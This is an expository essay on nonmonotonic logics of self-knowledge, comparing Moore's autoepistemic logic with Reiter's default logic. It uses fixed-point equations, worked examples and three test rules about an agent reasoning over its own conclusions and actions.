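# Nonmonotonic logics of self-knowledge as models for agents that act on what they can and cannot prove

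## Rules that depend on what an agent does not derive

In a nonmonotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Some of these logics model self-knowledge, with rules that refer to what the reasoner itself concludes or fails to conclude. A robot might follow the rule "if I cannot derive that the door is locked, open it". Whether the rule applies depends on everything the robot derives, which may in turn depend on whether the rule applies. Because of this circularity, a set of rules can have exactly one stable set of conclusions, several, or none. Logicians disagree about what the reasoner should believe when there are several or none.

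### Derivation, consistency and the operator L

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences from which a reasoner starts. A derivation is a finite chain of steps. Each step either takes a sentence from the theory or applies a rule of inference to sentences earlier in the chain. For instance, from "A" and "if A then B", the reasoner may derive "B". A theory is consistent if it does not yield both a sentence and its negation. A sentence is consistent with a theory if the theory does not yield the sentence's negation.

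Classical derivation is monotonic, meaning that if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′ (*Non-monotonic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). This is because a correct derivation stays correct when premises it does not use are added.

In everyday reasoning, new information can make you drop a conclusion even though all your earlier premises are still true. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) give an example in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. You want to talk to Professor Jones, who likes an espresso in the campus café after lunch. It is about one o'clock, so you conclude that she is in the café and set off. On the way you meet people leaving the building, and one of them tells you about a fire alarm, so you no longer conclude that she is there.

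The step you took had a hidden condition, namely that you had derived nothing about an alarm. To write such conditions down, logicians add an operator to the language. Lp means "the agent derives p", or equally "the agent believes p", and ¬Lp means that the agent does not. (Authors use other letters too, K above all; L stands for all of them here.) Your rule about Jones then reads:

(one o'clock ∧ ¬L alarm) → café

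The formula ¬L alarm is much weaker than L¬alarm. You never derived that there was no alarm, and you did not need to. The operator L can also express "it is consistent to assume p", a phrase many of these logics use. Since p is consistent with what the agent derives if the agent does not derive ¬p, the phrase becomes ¬L¬p.

The key question, according to Brewka and colleagues, is what the condition must be consistent with. Checking it against the list of starting facts is not enough, because the alarm might follow from those facts without being listed. The agent has to test the condition against everything it can reasonably accept, including the conclusions of its other rules, some of which may have ¬L conditions of their own. The instructions for working out what the agent can accept therefore refer to the very set they are meant to produce.

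### Why step-by-step derivation fails

The ordinary way to find the consequences of a theory is to start with the facts, add whatever follows from the rules, and repeat until nothing new appears. This works as long as the rules depend only on what the agent has derived. Once a condition of the form Lp is met, it stays met, so the order of the steps makes no difference and the agent never has to retract a conclusion.

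An agent that reasons in stages cannot safely draw a conclusion that depends on a condition of the form ¬Lp. Robert Moore explained in 1985 that this is so at any given stage "since something inferred at a later stage may invalidate" the conclusion (quoted in Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, 2011).

An obvious repair is to let the agent start afresh at every stage. It looks at what it derived last time, uses that to settle each L condition, and then derives everything again from the facts and from the rules whose conditions hold. A premature conclusion now has a chance to drop out. Denecker and colleagues use a theory of three lines to show that the repair is not enough:

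- P
- ¬LP → Q
- LQ → Q

Here P means "the fire alarm has gone off" and Q means "Jones is in the café". P is a fact. The second line has the agent assume that Jones is in the café unless it has derived an alarm. The third seems to add nothing, since it only lets the agent conclude Q if it has derived Q. The agent knows P, so the second line does not apply, and nothing else supports Q. The agent should therefore believe P and leave Q open, but the staged procedure gives a different result.

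| Stage | What the agent has derived | Rule whose condition holds | What the agent derives next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | ¬LP → Q | P, Q |
| 1 | P, Q | LQ → Q | P, Q |
| 2 | P, Q | LQ → Q | P, Q |

At the start the agent has not derived P, so ¬LP holds and the second line yields Q. One stage later the agent has derived P and the second line no longer applies, but Q is already among its conclusions, so the third line yields Q again. Nothing changes after that, and Q remains only because it was derived at the stage before.

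Without the third line, the agent would correct its mistake. At stage 1 it would find LP true, derive P alone, and stay there. The mistake becomes permanent when a loop preserves an early conclusion, and such loops can look more reasonable than LQ → Q. Suppose the agent believes that if it derives that Jones is in the café, she is having an espresso, and that if she is having an espresso, she is in the café. Both beliefs are sensible, but together they have the same effect as LQ → Q.

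For other theories, the procedure never settles. An agent might have two rules: "if I do not derive that Jones is in the café, she is in her office" and "if I do not derive that she is in her office, she is in the café". At stage 0 it has derived neither, so both rules apply and it places Jones in both rooms. At stage 1 it has derived both, so neither rule applies and it places her in neither room. It alternates between these two results forever and never reaches either of the two reasonable answers. Delaying the rules with ¬L conditions until the agent has derived everything else would fix the alarm theory, where the agent can derive P before testing for it. It does not help here, because each rule would have to wait for the other.

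### Sets that reproduce themselves

The founders of the field gave up on building the set of conclusions step by step and instead described the finished set by an equation. They used the notion of a fixed point, which is an input that an operation returns unchanged. Halving a number has one fixed point, 0. Squaring has two, 0 and 1, and adding one has none.

Here the operation takes a set of sentences S, a guess at everything the agent concludes. It treats each condition Lp as true if p is in S and false otherwise, and returns everything that then follows from the theory. If the result is S again, S is a fixed point, which means that an agent that believed exactly S and applied its rules would end up believing exactly S. The following sections use "belief set" for a set that a given logic accepts as everything the agent concludes from its theory. Logicians use equations of this general type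 to define such sets.

The alarm theory is small enough to check by hand, listing only P and Q and leaving out their logical consequences:

- The empty set fails, because with neither P nor Q derived the theory yields both.
- The set containing only Q fails too, since P is a fact and must come back.
- The set containing only P passes: LP is true, LQ is false, and the theory returns P and nothing more.
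- The set containing P and Q also passes, thanks to the third line.

The solutions now include the right answer, which the staged procedure never reached, but also the wrong one. With an equation, the agent's conclusions no longer depend on timing. Whether the equation also excludes conclusions like Q depends on how much of a candidate solution the agent may use in rebuilding it. Moore's equation and that of Raymond Reiter, who created default logic, differ on this point.

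Moore called such definitions "nonconstructive", meaning that they specify what a correct set looks like but give no method for finding one. In effect, the agent has to guess a set and then verify it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of Reiter's logic. Like the operations on numbers, a theory may have one fixed point, several or none. The encyclopedia's companion article, *Defeasible Reasoning*, describes the systems of the early 1980s as searches for a "cognitive equilibrium" that sometimes does not exist and sometimes exists in several incompatible versions.

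### Where these logics came from

Programmers used rules of this kind before logicians had a theory of them. In *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Sandewall (2006) recalls that his 1967 program had an operator called "unless". At a workshop in 1971 he proposed adding rules of the form "A, Unless B ⇒ C" to standard logic, meaning that C follows if the reasoner has proved A and cannot prove B. He saw at once that two such rules can block each other and so allow more than one outcome, and he suggested ranking them. Around the same time PLANNER, a programming language for AI that Carl Hewitt developed at MIT, gained a command that succeeded exactly when the attempt to prove its argument failed. PLANNER's users had to ensure that no beliefs supported each other circularly.

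In 1975, by Sandewall's account, Ivan Kramosil argued that nobody could give formalisms with such rules a meaningful semantics. Meanwhile, Jon Doyle at MIT was writing a "truth maintenance system", a program that records the reasons for each belief and marks the belief as "in" or "out" accordingly. Doyle required that the marks agree with the reasons and that the reasons not be circular. He found that several markings could meet both requirements, and considered this a natural result of the design. Reiter, by contrast, called default theories with more than one outcome "clearly unacceptable" in 1978, but he had softened this view by 1980.

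In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on nonmonotonic logic, now widely regarded as the point at which the field matured. It contained Reiter's default logic, a logic by Drew McDermott and Doyle, and a paper by John McCarthy on circumscription, which assumes as few exceptions as possible and does not use fixed points of this kind. In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, McDermott and Doyle had in mind active processes that must make predictions from incomplete information and then revise them. The 1979 report version of Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* similarly described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Both papers turned a generalization such as "most birds can fly" into a rule: if x is a bird and the reasoner has not derived that x cannot fly, conclude that x can fly.

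Moore noticed that the rule differs from the generalization. In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983; journal version 1985), he rebuilt the logic of McDermott and Doyle as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs, and called the result autoepistemic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the kind of reasoning Moore had in mind with an example that does not depend on what is usual. I conclude that I have no sister because I would know if I had one, and I do not know of any.

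"Most birds can fly" can be true while the bird in front of you cannot fly, so the conclusion that it flies may be wrong even when the premise is true. The conclusion that I have no sister is different because it depends on the premise that I would know if I had one. If I do have a sister and have never heard of her, that premise was false. Denecker and colleagues conclude more generally that new information can remove a conclusion of this kind, but that the conclusion was false only if one of the premises was. They also apply the point to Reiter, whose paper Moore did not discuss, and argue that default logic was always a logic of self-knowledge. That reading is contentious as a judgment about which logic is better, but it does justify using the same L for both.

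### Three test rules

In the examples so far, the agent reasons about a professor, and its conclusions do not affect where the professor is. An embedded decision procedure, by contrast, is a program that chooses an action by reasoning about a world that contains the program itself. Its choice is therefore one of the facts about that world, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency*, and the program may or may not derive which action it will choose before it acts. The standard example is a program that searches for proofs about the results of its own actions.

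For such a program, p and q can stand for actions. Let p be "I take the left-hand door" and q be "I take the right-hand door", and suppose the agent does whatever it concludes it does. Three small sets of rules serve as test cases for every logic in the following sections.

The self-supporting rule is Lp → p. For example, if I derive that I take the left-hand door, I take it. The rule is troublesome because it allows both believing p and not believing p, and the only support for p is p itself. The third line of the alarm theory had this form.

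The rule ¬Lp → p (if I do not derive that I take the left-hand door, I take it) is self-defeating because the agent has a reason to conclude p only as long as it has not concluded p.

The two-way pair consists of ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p. If I do not derive that I take the left-hand door, I take the right-hand one, and vice versa. The difficulty is that each rule applies only if the other's conclusion is not derived, and nothing in the pair favors one door over the other. The two rules about Jones's café and office have this form, as do the rules that Sandewall presented in 1971.

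Denecker and colleagues compare the self-supporting rule to the "truth sayer" in philosophy, the sentence "this sentence is true", which can consistently be called either true or false. They compare the self-defeating rule to the liar, "this sentence is false", which cannot consistently be called either.

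## Moore's autoepistemic logic and belief sets that support themselves

Moore asked what an ideally rational agent would believe if it started from given premises and could see all of its own beliefs. In his answer, the agent can hold a belief whose only support is that the agent holds it. Of the three test rules, only the self-supporting rule Lp → p allows such a belief, and logicians still disagree about whether allowing it is a defect.

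### An agent that sees its own beliefs

*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore 1985), a project report that reprints Moore's 1983 paper, describes an agent that has unlimited time and memory and never misses a consequence of its beliefs. No real agent is like this, but Moore thought that rational agents should come closer to the model as their resources grow.

Whether the agent's beliefs are true depends on both the world and what the agent believes. The world determines whether p is true, but Lp is true exactly when p is among the agent's beliefs, even if p is false.

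Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Moore compared L to words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Just as "I am hungry" can be true now and false an hour later, ¬Lp can be true of an agent with two premises and false once the agent has a third. Moore thought this was why reasoning about one's own beliefs is nonmonotonic.

Moore set two standards for the agent's beliefs. They must be sound, meaning that they are all true if the premises are true. They must also be complete, meaning that the agent believes everything that has to be true if its beliefs are true and it holds them.

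To express completeness as a condition on sets of sentences, Moore took over three requirements from Stalnaker. A set T is stable if it meets all of them:

- **Closure:** T contains every sentence that follows from T by ordinary propositional logic.
- **Positive introspection:** if φ is in T, then Lφ is in T.
- **Negative introspection:** if φ is not in T, then ¬Lφ is in T.

Moore proved that a set of beliefs is complete exactly when it is stable. If the set is also consistent, the agent is never wrong about its own beliefs. If the agent believed Lp without believing p, negative introspection would add ¬Lp, which contradicts Lp.

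A stable set is infinite, because if it contains p, it also contains Lp, LLp and so on. Its sentences without L nevertheless determine all the others, and Marek showed in *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic* how to build the whole set from them. The construction starts with the L-free sentences, adds Lφ for each one in the set and ¬Lφ for each one outside it, and closes the result under logic. It then does the same for sentences with one layer of L, then two, and so on. Every consistent, logically closed set of L-free sentences is the L-free part of exactly one stable set. To describe a belief set for the test rules, it is therefore enough to say whether the agent believes p and q.

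Stability does not limit what the agent may believe about the world. An agent with no premises could believe that it takes the left-hand door, add the required beliefs about that belief, and be stable, so a further condition has to tie beliefs to premises.

### The equation for an expansion

Moore's equation does this:

T = Cn(I ∪ {Lφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T})

I is the set of premises, T is the candidate for everything the agent believes, and φ stands for any sentence of the language, including sentences that contain L. The set {Lφ : φ ∈ T} contains Lφ for every sentence the agent believes, and {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T} contains ¬Lφ for every sentence it does not believe. The sign ∪ joins these sets to I, and Cn takes everything that follows from the result by propositional logic. Cn treats Lp as another atomic sentence, like p or q, so Lp has no connection to p unless a premise supplies one.

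A set T that solves the equation is an expansion of I. Since T contains everything on the right-hand side, it includes the premises and is stable. Since T contains nothing else, the agent can derive each of its beliefs from the premises and the two lists. Moore called such a set "grounded" in the premises and proved that this condition is equivalent to soundness. The following sections use "grounded" in a stronger sense, which requires the agent to derive every belief from the facts without assuming it. Moore's agent may use Lp, the fact that it believes p, to derive p.

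The equation also has a version in terms of possible worlds, which Moore (1984), in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, introduced because the original definition made it hard to prove that a given theory has any expansions. A world settles the truth of every atomic sentence, so with p and q there are four worlds. The agent's state of belief is the set B of worlds that it considers possible. It believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every world in B, which means that a larger B contains fewer beliefs about the world. In the formulation of Denecker and colleagues, B is an expansion if

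B = {w : every premise is true at w when L is evaluated over B}

To test a given B, we check every world, including those outside B. We take the truth values of p and q from the world and those of Lp and Lq from B, and keep the world if all the premises come out true. B is an expansion if the worlds we keep are exactly the worlds in B.

### Finding the expansions of a finite theory

For a finite theory, the agent does not have to search through infinite sets. Marek, Shvarts and Truszczyński, in *Modal nonmonotonic logics*, give a characterization that turns the search into a finite series of guesses:

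1. List every formula of the form Lφ that occurs in the premises.
2. Guess which of these formulas are true. Add Lφ to the premises for each φ that the agent is to believe, and ¬Lφ for each of the others.
3. Derive what follows by propositional logic.
4. Accept the guess if the agent can derive every φ that it was to believe and none of the others.

With n formulas on the list there are 2ⁿ guesses. Each guess that passes gives exactly one expansion, a correspondence that *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* (2010) credits to Ilkka Niemelä. (The search can be expensive: deciding whether an expansion exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that includes NP, according to *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*.)

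The test rules are small enough to go through every guess.

| Premises | Guess: the agent believes | It then derives | Expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp → p | p | p | yes |
| Lp → p | not p | nothing about p | yes |
| ¬Lp → p | p | nothing about p | no |
| ¬Lp → p | not p | p | no |
| ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | p and q | neither p nor q | no |
| ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | p only | p | yes |
| ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | q only | q | yes |
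| ¬Lp → q, ¬Lq → p | neither | p and q | no |

Here "not p" means only that the agent lacks the belief p.

The self-supporting rule Lp → p, where p means that the agent takes the left-hand door, has two expansions. In one, the agent has no opinion about whether it takes that door, and in the other it believes that it does. The second expansion leaves out the world where p is false, because the rule is false there. But the rule is false there only because Lp is true, and Lp is true only because the agent has already left that world out.

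The self-defeating rule ¬Lp → p has no expansion. A stable set that contains the rule must also contain p, since otherwise it would contain ¬Lp and the rule would yield p. But once the agent believes p, the rule no longer gives it a reason to believe p. Moore attributed this to L referring to the whole belief set. Each attempt to complete the set changes what L refers to, and with this rule the resulting set never matches the one L refers to.

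The two-way pair has one expansion with p and one with q. The agent cannot believe both p and q, because if it did, both rules would be true even in a world where it takes neither door. Its beliefs could then be false while its premises were true, so they would not be sound. In the expansion with p, the agent believes that it takes the left-hand door but does not believe ¬q, so it leaves open whether it also takes the right-hand one. To rule that out, the agent needs another premise.

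Moore distinguished the agent's view of such cases from an outside observer's. The agent has one expansion or the other, but an observer who knows only the premises, and that the agent is ideally rational, can rely only on the sentences that all expansions share. For the two-way pair, these include "p or q" but neither p nor q alone. The self-defeating rule has no expansion, so the observer's theory is inconsistent.

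### What Moore changed in McDermott and Doyle's scheme

McDermott and Doyle had used a similar equation. In its general form it reads

T = Cn_S(I ∪ {¬Lφ : φ ∉ T})

where Cn_S takes everything that follows in a logic S. The agent gets a list of what it does not believe, but no list of what it believes. Any knowledge of its own beliefs has to come from S.

In their first version, S was ordinary logic without any rules for L. Moore objected that such agents know everything about what they do not believe but may know nothing about what they do believe. For example, the premises p and ¬Lp have a consistent solution in which the agent believes p and also believes that it does not believe p.

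McDermott tried to repair this in 1982 by taking S to be a modal logic, which has its own axioms and rules for an operator such as L. He added the rule that from φ the agent may derive Lφ, and considered several standard sets of axioms. The axioms that matter here are:

- **K:** L(φ → ψ) → (Lφ → Lψ). The agent believes what follows from its beliefs by this kind of step.
- **D:** Lφ → ¬L¬φ. The agent does not believe both a sentence and its negation.
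- **4:** Lφ → LLφ. If the agent believes φ, it believes that it does.
- **5:** ¬Lφ → L¬Lφ. If the agent does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. This is negative introspection.
- **Infallibility:** Lφ → φ. Whatever the agent believes is true.

McDermott found that with S5 the scheme yields exactly the consequences of ordinary S5, so it is no longer nonmonotonic. S5, which has K, 4, 5 and infallibility, had looked like the best description of a perfectly introspective agent.

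Moore traced the failure to infallibility, writing that "an agent who assumes that he is infallible is liable to believe anything". Suppose that a candidate set contains p, and therefore Lp. If the set is consistent, it does not contain ¬Lp, so the scheme supplies the premise ¬L¬Lp, meaning that the agent does not believe that it does not believe p. By the contrapositive of axiom 5, Lp follows, and infallibility then yields p. The agent has derived p only because p was already in the candidate set, and it could do the same for any other sentence consistent with its premises. Since almost anything can appear in some solution, no sentence of the form ¬Lφ appears in all of them, and nonmonotonic conclusions depend on such sentences.

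Moore's agent believes that its beliefs are true. Every stable set contains Lφ → φ for every φ, because the conditional follows from φ if the agent believes φ and from ¬Lφ if it does not. This is harmless when Lφ → φ is only a conclusion, but when it is a premise, the agent can use its belief in φ to derive φ. The self-supporting rule adopts this conditional as a premise for a single sentence.

The remedy was to drop the infallibility axiom and keep the others, which leaves the logic K45. Moore's equation does not need the K45 axioms, since the set {Lφ : φ ∈ T} supplies what the agent knows about its beliefs. He proved that adding these axioms to the premises leaves the expansions unchanged.

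Grigori Shvarts later proved that the consistent solutions of Moore's equation are those of McDermott and Doyle's scheme with S = K45, although the equation looks like a different kind of definition. Marek and colleagues report more generally that every modal logic that includes axiom 5 and is no stronger than KD45 yields the same expansions, so an agent with axiom 5 alone ends up with the same beliefs as one that also has K, D and 4.

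The derivation that ruined S5 explains why. If the agent does not believe ¬Lp, axiom 5 (negative introspection) yields Lp. The list of what the agent does not believe therefore produces the whole list of what it believes, and Moore's second list becomes superfluous. Negative introspection also makes self-support possible, because the agent obtains Lp without first deriving p. Without infallibility the derivation normally stops at Lp, but if the premises include Lp → p, it continues to p.

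In *Modal logic for default reasoning*, Marek and Truszczyński prevented this kind of self-support by replacing K45 with a logic that has no axioms for L, only the rule for deriving Lφ from φ. The agent then has to derive p before it can use Lp, so the self-supporting rule keeps only the expansion without p. Marek and Truszczyński proved that the change affects only theories whose rules include conditions of the form Lφ. The self-defeating rule and the two-way pair have only conditions of the form ¬Lφ, so the rule still has no expansion and the pair still has two.

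### Beliefs that make themselves true

Some beliefs of real people seem to have the structure of Lp → p. Denecker and colleagues, who prefer Reiter's logic overall, give two examples in Moore's defense. The first is a scientist's self-confidence:

- L(I can solve hard problems) → I am happy
- I am happy → I am relaxed
- I am relaxed → I can solve hard problems

The second is the placebo effect:

- L(I get better) → I am optimistic
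- I am optimistic → I get better

Each theory has one expansion in which the agent holds the belief and one in which it does not. On this account, a placebo moves the patient from one expansion to the other. A logic that allowed only the expansion without the belief could not represent a patient who recovers because they expect to.

Moore's soundness theorem strengthens the case by showing that if the premises are true, everything in an expansion is true, including the beliefs that support themselves. The optimistic patient's belief is correct because, given how optimism affects the illness, a patient who expects to get better will get better.

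But the theorem only helps if the premises stay true once the agent has adopted the belief. In the placebo case they do, because the belief causes the recovery. Compare an agent who accepts "if I derive that Jones is in the café, she is there" because it has always been careful about such conclusions. If it now concludes that she is in the café on the strength of this premise alone, it has not been careful, and the premise may well be false. Both rules have the form Lp → p, and nothing in Moore's equation separates them. (Decisions, where an agent's conclusion about its own action can bring the action about, need separate treatment.)

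The main objection is that the agent knows more than its premises give it. Marek and Truszczyński point out that in the expansion of Lp → p that contains p, p is a consequence only because the agent chooses to assume that it knows p. Moore had noticed this himself and wrote that it is as if the agent could acquire a belief and "justify it later", whereas in McDermott's modal version the justification has to come first.

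Later authors have mostly regarded this as a fault. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* (2014) calls such beliefs "unfounded" and "self-justifying", but criticizes them only mildly, as "not always desirable". *Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic* (2019) covers a related language for logic programs that refer to their own consequences, and reports that all authors in that field find self-supported derivations counterintuitive. It adds that they had mostly argued from examples, without formally defining what they were rejecting.

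Denecker and colleagues argue from Moore's own account of derivation, not from intuition alone. Moore accepted that an agent can safely derive conclusions in stages from rules without conditions of the form ¬Lφ, and Lp → p is such a rule. An agent that starts with no conclusions and applies this rule never derives p. By Moore's account, the agent should therefore not believe p, yet the belief set that contains p also satisfies his equation.

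This objection is convincing if L means "the agent derives". It is weaker if L means "the agent believes", since people can acquire beliefs without deriving them. The patient's optimism comes from the pill, and the two premises explain only why it lasts. Moore's expansions are the states in which such an agent can remain, however it reached them. A program whose conclusions all come from its premises has no way to reach the expansion with p.

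### What "all I know" leaves open

The objection depends on the assumption that the agent has only its premises to go on. Hector Levesque made this assumption explicit in 1990, in a logic with an operator for "all I know". Without the assumption, the agent might believe any number of things besides its premises. The rule "if I do not derive that the door is locked, open it" would then be useless, because the agent could already believe, for reasons not in its premises, that the door is locked.

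The possible-worlds equation splits the assumption in two. The first part is that every world in B satisfies the premises, so the agent believes them. The second, Moore's version of "that is all I know", is that every world that satisfies the premises is in B, so the agent believes nothing more. But because the premises contain L, whether a world satisfies them depends on what the agent believes. If the agent believes p, the world without p fails Lp → p, so the agent can exclude that world and still count as knowing only Lp → p.

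Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses made the idea precise in another way. In their logic of minimal knowledge, the agent's belief set is the stable set that contains the premises and has the fewest L-free beliefs. With the premise Lp → p, the agent does not believe p, which is the answer Moore's critics want. If the only premise is Lp, "I believe p", the agent has no expansion in Moore's logic, because it cannot derive p. Under minimal knowledge, it believes p and whatever follows, and Denecker and colleagues see no obvious argument against this if the premise describes an agent's state of mind.

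The same approach applies to the self-defeating rule, ¬Lp → p. A stable set contains this rule exactly when it contains p, so in the smallest stable set with the rule, the agent believes p. An agent with minimal knowledge would therefore conclude that it takes the left-hand door, whereas Moore's agent has no acceptable belief set. Both agents are fully introspective, and both can claim to believe no more than they have to.

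Halpern's *A Critical Reexamination of Default Logic, Autoepistemic Logic, and Only Knowing* (1997) compares the original definitions of Reiter's logic, Moore's logic and the two accounts of "only knowing" with the intuitions behind them. According to Denecker and colleagues, Halpern found gaps and ambiguities in these intuitions and showed that they allow several non-equivalent formalizations. The phrases "ideally rational", "fully introspective" and "all I know" do not single out Moore's equation.

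Denecker and colleagues reply that most of the vagueness comes from the agent. They propose leaving the agent out and reading Lp strictly as "p follows from this very theory". On that reading, the premise Lp is inconsistent, because the theory provides no way to prove p, and the self-supporting rule yields nothing. This narrows the choice considerably, but it assumes in advance that only derivation counts as a reason for belief, which is what the placebo patient and Moore's critics disagree about.

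## Reiter's default logic and conclusions built up from the facts

In Reiter's default logic, an agent believes only what it can derive from its facts step by step. It can still draw conclusions from what it has not derived, as in "if I have not derived an alarm, Jones is in the café". A condition Lp holds only once the agent has derived p, whereas the agent checks a condition ¬Lp against its finished belief set. The self-supporting rule Lp → p therefore gives the agent no way to derive p.

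### Defaults and default theories

A default is a rule with three parts:

A : B / C

A is the prerequisite, B the justification and C the conclusion. The agent may conclude C if it has derived A and if B is consistent with everything it believes. The name "justification" is slightly misleading, since the agent needs no reason to believe B and only has to lack the belief ¬B. In terms of L, the prerequisite stands for LA and the justification for ¬L¬B. A default can have several justifications, each of which must be consistent with the agent's beliefs, or none. It can also lack a prerequisite, and then we write : B / C.

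Brewka and colleagues apply the default "professor : teaches / teaches" to Professor Jones. If the agent knows that she is a professor and believes nothing that rules out her teaching, it concludes that she teaches. If it also knows that she chairs her department and that chairs do not teach, the default does not apply.

A default theory is a pair (D, W), where W is a set of sentences the agent takes as certain and D is a set of defaults. An extension is a belief set of such a theory. An extension E must contain W, everything that follows from E in classical logic, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in E and whose justifications are consistent with E.

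These requirements allow unsupported beliefs, even if we also require E to be as small as possible. Suppose W is empty and the only default is ": museum open / I go to the museum". The set containing "the museum is not open" and its consequences meets all three requirements, because that belief blocks the default. No smaller set does, since without the belief the default would apply and the set would lack its conclusion. Yet nothing in the theory supports the belief that the museum is not open.

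### Guessing the belief set and rebuilding it

Reiter's solution was an operator Γ that takes a guess S and returns what the agent can derive if it uses S only to check justifications. Γ(S) is the smallest set U such that

1. U contains W,
2. U contains everything that follows from U in classical logic, and
3. for every default A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C in D, if A is in U and S yields none of ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ, then C is in U.

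A set E is an extension if E = Γ(E). Under the third clause, a default applies if its prerequisite is in U, the set under construction, and its justifications are consistent with S, the guess. Once S is fixed, each default whose justifications are consistent with S works like an ordinary rule of inference, "from A, infer C", and the agent can ignore the other defaults.

Reiter also gave a version in stages:

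E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = Cn(Eᵢ) ∪ {C : A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C is in D, Eᵢ yields A, and E yields none of ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ}

Cn again gives everything that follows by classical logic. E is an extension if it equals the union of the stages E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. The agent derives each prerequisite at some finite stage, but the definition of the stages uses the finished set E, so the agent has to guess E before it can start.

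The alarm theory from the first section is an example. P ("the fire alarm has gone off") is a fact, and the two rules become the defaults ": ¬P / Q" and "Q : / Q", where Q places Jones in the café. The unwanted guess, which contains both P and Q, blocks the first default because it contains P. The second default has no justification to check, but its prerequisite is Q, which the agent never derives because it starts from P alone. The stages therefore yield P without Q, and the guess fails. For the guess that contains only P, the stages yield the same guess, and this is the theory's one extension.

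Extensions are therefore grounded in the strict sense, which Moore's expansions need not be. Denecker and colleagues describe this idea as requiring a justification for knowledge but not for ignorance. The agent can assume that it doesn't know whatever the guess leaves out, but it has to derive everything the guess contains.

### The three test rules as defaults

Every extension consists of the facts W, the conclusions of some of the defaults, and whatever follows from these, so n defaults give at most 2ⁿ candidates to check. For the test rules, W is empty. A condition ¬Lp becomes the justification ¬p, since ¬p is consistent with the agent's beliefs exactly when the agent does not believe p.

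| Defaults | Guess: the agent believes | Defaults it may use | It then derives | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p : / p | p | p : / p | nothing about p | no |
| p : / p | not p | p : / p | nothing about p | yes |
| : ¬p / p | p | none | nothing about p | no |
| : ¬p / p | not p | : ¬p / p | p | no |
| : ¬p / q and : ¬q / p | p and q | none | neither p nor q | no |
| : ¬p / q and : ¬q / p | p only | : ¬q / p | p | yes |
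| : ¬p / q and : ¬q / p | q only | : ¬p / q | q | yes |
| : ¬p / q and : ¬q / p | neither | both | p and q | no |

As before, "not p" means only that the agent lacks the belief p.

Only the first row differs from the result in Moore's logic, where an agent that guessed p could use Lp as a premise and derive p from it. Reiter's agent can use the default only after it has derived p, and nothing else lets it derive p. A general theorem that no extension contains another also implies that the self-supporting rule could not have both of Moore's belief sets as extensions, because the one with p contains all the L-free sentences of the one without it.

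The self-defeating rule still has no extension, and the two-way pair still has two. In the extension with p, the agent takes the left-hand door because it does not derive that it takes the right-hand one, and it does not derive that because it already believes p. This reasoning is also circular, but it depends partly on what the agent does not believe, and Reiter's definition excludes only circles made up entirely of prerequisites.

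### Why normal defaults always have an extension

A default is normal if its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in A : B / B. "Professor : teaches / teaches" is normal. Reiter proved that a theory has at least one extension if all its defaults are normal.

If W is inconsistent, the set of all sentences is the only extension. Otherwise, an agent can construct one as follows:

1. List the defaults in any order, and start with everything that follows from W.
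2. Find the first default A : B / B on the list such that the agent has derived A but has derived neither B nor ¬B.
3. Add B and whatever now follows, then go back to step 2. Stop if there is no such default.

Let E be everything the agent has collected. If there are infinitely many defaults, E is the union of an infinite sequence of stages. E is consistent because the agent never added a conclusion whose negation it had already derived. We still have to show that E passes Reiter's test.

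With normal defaults, a later conclusion cannot contradict the justification of a default that the agent used earlier. Once the agent has used A : B / B, the justification B is in E, and a consistent set that contains B does not yield ¬B. The agent also does not overlook any default that it should have used. Each default further up the list can be used ahead of a later one only once, so the agent eventually reaches every default that remains applicable. Rebuilding from W, with E as the guess, therefore returns E.

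The construction makes the guess unnecessary, which is unusual in these logics. Different orders of the list can produce different extensions, and every extension comes from at least one order. Any two different extensions contradict each other. If we add more normal defaults, each old extension either remains an extension or becomes part of a larger one, a property called semi-monotonicity.

None of the three test rules is normal, but an agent that knows it cannot take both doors can express the choice between them with normal defaults. It puts ¬(p ∧ q) in W and uses the defaults ": p / p" and ": q / q". This theory has two extensions, one with p and ¬q and one with q and ¬p. The self-defeating rule has no normal counterpart, because its conclusion contradicts its justification and a normal default's conclusion must be the same as its justification.

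### How further conditions remove the guarantee

In the report version of his paper, Reiter described normal defaults as a very large class of common defaults, and in 1980 he claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are normal. He withdrew the claim the same year. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) found that it holds only if we ignore how defaults interact. For example, high-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. An agent with these two normal defaults concludes that a dropout is employed, which neither generalization warrants.

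Their remedy was to add a condition to the justification:

adult : employed ∧ ¬dropout / employed

The agent can no longer apply the default to someone it knows is a dropout, but it can still apply it to adults about whom it knows nothing else. A default like this, whose justification combines its conclusion with a further condition, is called semi-normal. Reiter and Criscuolo called the remedy "particularly unpleasant" because of its drawbacks, and they preferred normal defaults where possible. Here the agent can use the additional generalization that adults are typically not dropouts to conclude by default that an adult is not a dropout, and then apply a normal default for adults who are not dropouts.

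An extension is then no longer guaranteed to exist. In the proof, the agent's conclusion prevented later defaults from contradicting the justification. It still does so for "employed", but "¬dropout" is not part of the conclusion, so another default may contradict it.

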